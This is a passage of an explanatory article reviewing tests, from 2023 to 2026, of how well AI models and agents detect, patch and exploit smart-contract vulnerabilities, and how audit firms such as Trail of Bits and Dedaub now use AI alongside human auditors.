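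The headline's "can't" is a stronger claim than the tests support. They show only what one team achieved with Codex in four months, and the team acknowledges that a better prompt might have succeeded. The results support much better the narrower claim in the body of the post, that the technology was "not yet ready for security audits".

Trail of Bits built Toucan to make its auditors better, not replace them, so the headline also doesn't address the tool's purpose. A direct test of that purpose would have compared auditors who used Toucan with auditors who didn't, but the firm reported no such comparison.

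Four months later, the firm's chief executive told a US financial regulator's advisory committee that the field needed benchmarks comparing AI with both the best existing tools and human experts (Guido, 2023, *How AI will affect cybersecurity*). He also said that, in the firm's experience, AI could help a mid-level practitioner work at an expert's level.

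## How was the finding received, and has it held up?

Trail of Bits' post seems to have attracted little public response, but other researchers reached similar conclusions in the following months. Models have since improved, and AI agents now usually find simple cases of re-entrancy and missing access control, which Codex often got wrong. But in autumn 2026 they still missed about half of the serious bugs in one audit firm's past reports.

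### Reactions and similar tests in 2023

The post seems to have had almost no press coverage or forum discussion. A Cointelegraph story with a nearly identical headline is about a test by OpenZeppelin, not about Toucan.

GPT-4 got more attention. ForkLog's *GPT-4 Identifies Vulnerability in Ethereum-based Smart Contract* reported that on the day the model came out, Coinbase director Conor Grogan gave it the code of a live Ethereum contract, and it pointed out several flaws. Hackers had used one of them to attack the contract in 2018. GPT-4's training data ran until September 2021, so it may have included descriptions of the attack.

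In *Can ChatGPT Audit Smart Contracts?*, Tong, who worked for the audit firm Zellic, called such demonstrations cherry-picked, including one Tong had posted. Tong then gave GPT-4 a short contract that takes token deposits and issues receipts. Its two-line `redeem` function never checks that a receipt is genuine, so an attacker can forge one and withdraw other people's deposits. GPT-4 missed this flaw in all 10 tries, even when Tong supplied one function at a time and told it to treat inputs as potentially malicious. In one try, it picked out `redeem` but invented a different, unimportant bug there. This was only one contract, but it was too short for length to explain the failure.

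OpenZeppelin's test used Ethernaut, a series of puzzles in which players attack flawed contracts. Wakabayashi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code of each puzzle and asked whether it contained a vulnerability, sometimes adding hints. GPT-4 did much worse on the 5 puzzles published after its training data ended. If all 28 puzzles had been equally hard, results this poor on the newer ones would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. The gap could reflect GPT-4's prior exposure to the older puzzles, but the newer ones may also be harder.

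Some of GPT-4's mistakes resembled Codex's. On one puzzle, GPT-4 invented a flaw and wrongly claimed that an attacker couldn't become the contract's owner. On another, it failed even after the testers explained how to get past two of the contract's checks. OpenZeppelin's machine learning lead said the weaknesses of such models were "too great to use reliably for security", according to Blockworks' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Shows Limited Success in ID’ing Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*. OpenZeppelin had more hope for models trained specifically to detect re-entrancy. It reported a false-positive rate below 1% in early experiments, but didn't say how many real flaws those models missed.

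### The test on 52 hacked contracts

In the largest of these tests, published in June 2023 as *Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?*, David, Zhou and colleagues collected 52 contracts from which attackers had stolen almost $1 billion in total. They sorted the flaws into 38 types, including re-entrancy and the manipulation of pricing oracles, then asked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude whether each contract had each type of flaw.

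The researchers report that the models identified 40% of the flaws, which sounds moderately good. But the models also said yes almost as often when the flaw was not on the list for that contract:

| | Yes when the flaw was listed | Yes when it was not listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32 of 73 (44%) | 740 of 1,868 (40%) |
| Claude | 26 of 73 (36%) | 578 of 1,868 (31%) |

A yes from either model was therefore only slightly more informative than a coin toss. About 4% of the yes answers were correct, and GPT-4 averaged 14 false positives per contract. Trail of Bits had noticed that Codex also tended to answer yes.

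These figures may understate the models' ability. The list covered only flaws linked to the known attacks, so some of the "false" positives may have been real flaws that nobody had exploited. The prompt also limited the models to yes-or-no answers, so they couldn't write out their reasoning first, as Codex could in Toucan.

David and colleagues used the version of GPT-4 with a higher text limit, which Trail of Bits had hoped would give better results. Nearly 90% of the contracts fit within that limit, but the model still had trouble telling flawed code from safe code.

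The models did much better on five contracts that the researchers wrote and planted with either 2 or 15 flaws. In the best case, GPT-4 found 78.7% of the planted flaws. Trail of Bits had attributed a similar contrast in Codex's results to its training data, but that explanation is weaker here because the contracts were new. Another possible explanation is that planted flaws are easier to find.

The two groups disagreed mainly about the false positives. Trail of Bits had decided that the models' ability to find real flaws wasn't worth the work of checking their output. David and colleagues thought it was, though they agreed that human auditors were still necessary.

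### AI agents on benchmarks in 2026

Trail of Bits was still cautious in November 2024, when it said it had reviewed contracts written with AI help whose code fit familiar patterns but not the custom situation it had to handle. By 2026, though, researchers were mostly testing agents, in which a model can read files, run programs and react to the results over many steps, whereas Codex could only respond to the text in its prompt.

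*Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. The benchmark contains 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them public competitions to find bugs. It tests agents separately on detecting the flaws, patching them without breaking the contract, and exploiting them to steal funds on a private test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the newer models that share the Codex name, scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier.

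OpenAI's page gives no percentages for the other two tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported the best launch scores as 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for patching, on a version of the benchmark with 120 flaws. OpenAI noted that agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw instead of checking the rest of the code.

OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that most of the audits dated from 2024 and 2025, so the models had probably seen the reports in training. It also reviewed the newest part of the dataset and judged at least four of its high-severity flaws impossible to exploit. One supposed attack relied on integer overflow, which the contract's version of Solidity prevents. Another relied on re-entrancy, but would fail because every nested call reduces the attacker's balance, and the contract cancels the whole transaction if that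 balance would fall below zero. If OpenZeppelin is right, the benchmark's answer key contained false positives about two of the concepts Trail of Bits had tested Codex on.

Four flaws out of 120 could change a score by at most 3.3 percentage points, enough to reorder closely ranked agents but not to change the overall results. A bigger concern is that the models may have seen the flaws in training. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), researchers connected with the security firm BlockSec, tested for this directly in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They reran the benchmark with more combinations of models and agent software, then added 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data.

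The table gives the best score on each task, and the scores in each row come from different agents. It also includes a newer benchmark of 541 past attacks, from *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Detection | Exploitation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | 45.6% (launch version) | 71.0% | 41.5% (launch version) |
| BlockSec's rerun of EVMbench | 47.5% | 61.1% | Not tested |
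| BlockSec's 22 new attacks | 65.0% | 0% | Not tested |
| CyberChainBench | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

Detection rates didn't fall sharply on the new attacks, so the agents can't have relied entirely on memory. The best agent found 13 of the 20 flaws for which its answers could be graded, or 65%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 82%. The sample is too small to show that the new attacks were easier to detect than the EVMbench flaws.

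Success at exploitation did collapse, as five agents with up to six hours for each attack failed to make a profit in any of the 110 attempts. The agents gave up after failed transactions, didn't know enough about the other contracts involved, or couldn't put together the necessary sequence of loans, approvals and trades.

Huang and colleagues later got a very different result. Their best agent, which used GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit on 200 past attacks, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The model was newer than any in BlockSec's test, but its training data may also have included descriptions of the attacks, so we can't tell how much of the difference reflects progress.

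The kinds of flaw that agents detect have changed more clearly since 2023. Peng and colleagues found that missing access controls and simple re-entrancies were among the easiest EVMbench flaws, and all 26 combinations of model and software solved one of these tasks. Two models found a price oracle that could be manipulated, the kind of flaw that Trail of Bits had quickly given up trying to find with Codex. The hardest flaws involved subtle rounding errors, rules specific to one project, or interactions across several contracts. On one project that no agent solved, Claude Opus 4.6, the top model for detection, described the flawed part as secure.

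None of these detection scores accounts for false positives, because OpenAI had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's extra reports were mistakes or real flaws that the human auditors had missed. An agent that wastes an auditor's time with false positives, as Toucan did, could therefore still score well on EVMbench.

### A direct comparison with human auditors

In November 2026, Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* published a comparison that was missing in 2023, between AI agents and human auditors reviewing the same code. Mansouri's firm, Dedaub, had the agents review the code from eight of its past audits without seeing the reports. Six of the projects used Solidity, and two used languages for other blockchains. Each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. The agents ranged from a top model with one short prompt to systems that mapped the project,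 searched it in parallel and tried to prove each flaw before reporting it.

On the Solidity projects, the typical agent found 45% of the 22 bugs that the auditors had rated medium severity or above. Four months earlier, the figure was 23%. Across all eight projects, the agents did much better on the most serious bugs:

| Severity | Bugs in the human reports | Bugs that at least one agent also found |
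|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, 2 of them high-severity and 14 medium. Adding these to the 61 gives 77 known serious bugs. The human teams found 61 of them (79%), and the agents together found 48 (62%). This comparison is fairer than the 52% in the table, which counts only bugs in the human reports. It still favors the agents in one respect, because it combines results from many systems, whereas each project had only one human team.

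Dedaub also looked at the ten findings that each agent rated most severe in each audit. On average, 4.5 were already in the human report and about one was a serious bug the auditors had missed. This suggests that an auditor would find something useful in about half of an agent's top findings, across all kinds of flaw. It doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the agents themselves rated the rest as minor. Toucan's precision was similar or better, but each of its tests covered only one kind of flaw.

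Most of the improvement came from the models. A single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra beat the specialized systems that Dedaub had tested in June. Specialized systems still helped. The best one found 60% of the serious Solidity bugs, compared with 45% for a plain model. But Dedaub's heaviest system cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. The firm had rerun that system on only four projects.

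Dedaub ran each agent only once. It also sells audits, so it had an interest in showing that customers still need them. If it had published any of the reports, the newer models may have seen them in training. The original auditors had not used AI, so the test doesn't show how well auditors and agents work together. Mansouri concluded that agents were already good at finding at least one serious bug in a project, but an audit has to find as many as possible and judge whether the code is ready to use.

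### Trail of Bits' use of AI since 2025

Trail of Bits now uses AI widely in its audits, though in a different way from Toucan. Its *Level up your Solidity LLM tooling with Slither-MCP* (2025) introduced a program that lets a model query Slither while it works. The model can retrieve a function's source code, the functions that call it, or the results of Slither's detectors.

If a project contains two token contracts, one for real use and one for testing, a model that searches the files for a `transfer` function may read the wrong version. Slither can look up the right one, and giving the model such facts helps prevent mistakes. In 2023, Trail of Bits had hoped for the reverse, that Codex would correct Slither's mistakes. The new approach could help with the relationships between functions that GPT-4 had struggled to follow, but the firm published no measurements of how much it improves audits.

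Trail of Bits did publish a measurement for another tool. Its *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) describes a way to find arithmetic that mixes incompatible units. For example, a lending contract might record debts in ether and collateral in dollars. If the programmer forgot to convert between them, someone with $100 of collateral could borrow 100 ether.

The plugin first uses a model to list the basic units in a project. Several agents then label the variables and calculations with those units, and extend the labels to functions that call one another. The plugin then looks for labels that don't match and sorts the mismatches by severity. The model mainly works out what each number means, which is easier to check than a verdict on whether the code is safe.

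Trail of Bits tested the plugin on unit errors from several audits, with 10 runs per project. The plugin found an average of 93% of the errors, compared with 50% for an ordinary prompt, and its results varied less. The audits were unpublished, so the models were probably not trained on the answers. But the test covered only one class of bug, and the firm didn't report the number of bugs or false positives.

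Trail of Bits also criticized tools that give a model descriptions and examples of certain flaws and then tell it to search for them. It said these often do much worse than simply asking the model to find the bugs. Toucan's ownership chain worked similarly, so some of the work put into it might be unnecessary or even harmful with a current model.

Agents can also build analysis tools for programming languages that have none. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm prepared to audit Miden, a system with its own low-level language and almost no tools for developers. Over six months, agents built a code navigator, a static analyzer and a decompiler. They also built a mathematical model of the system, which led to 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of the code were correct. The tools helped find a missing check that would have let an attacker forge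 signatures and steal users' funds.

Guido, the firm's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that on some engagements its auditors had gone from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. An auditor runs many specialized agents on the code at once, then checks their results. The firm has also relaxed its 2023 rule against sending clients' code to an AI provider, and now has a list of tools approved for use with that code.

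Auditors using AI found the 200 bugs a week, and Guido doesn't say how serious the bugs were or whether any of the projects used Solidity. Such engagements are probably unusual. If AI was responsible for the whole increase, it found more than 90% of the bugs on these engagements, but it was the first to find only about 20% of the bugs the firm reports overall.

An auditor still validates every bug that AI finds before it goes into a report. At half an hour each, 200 bugs would take 100 hours to check, even if all were real. According to the summary of a 2026 talk by Guido, the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to judging which ones matter.
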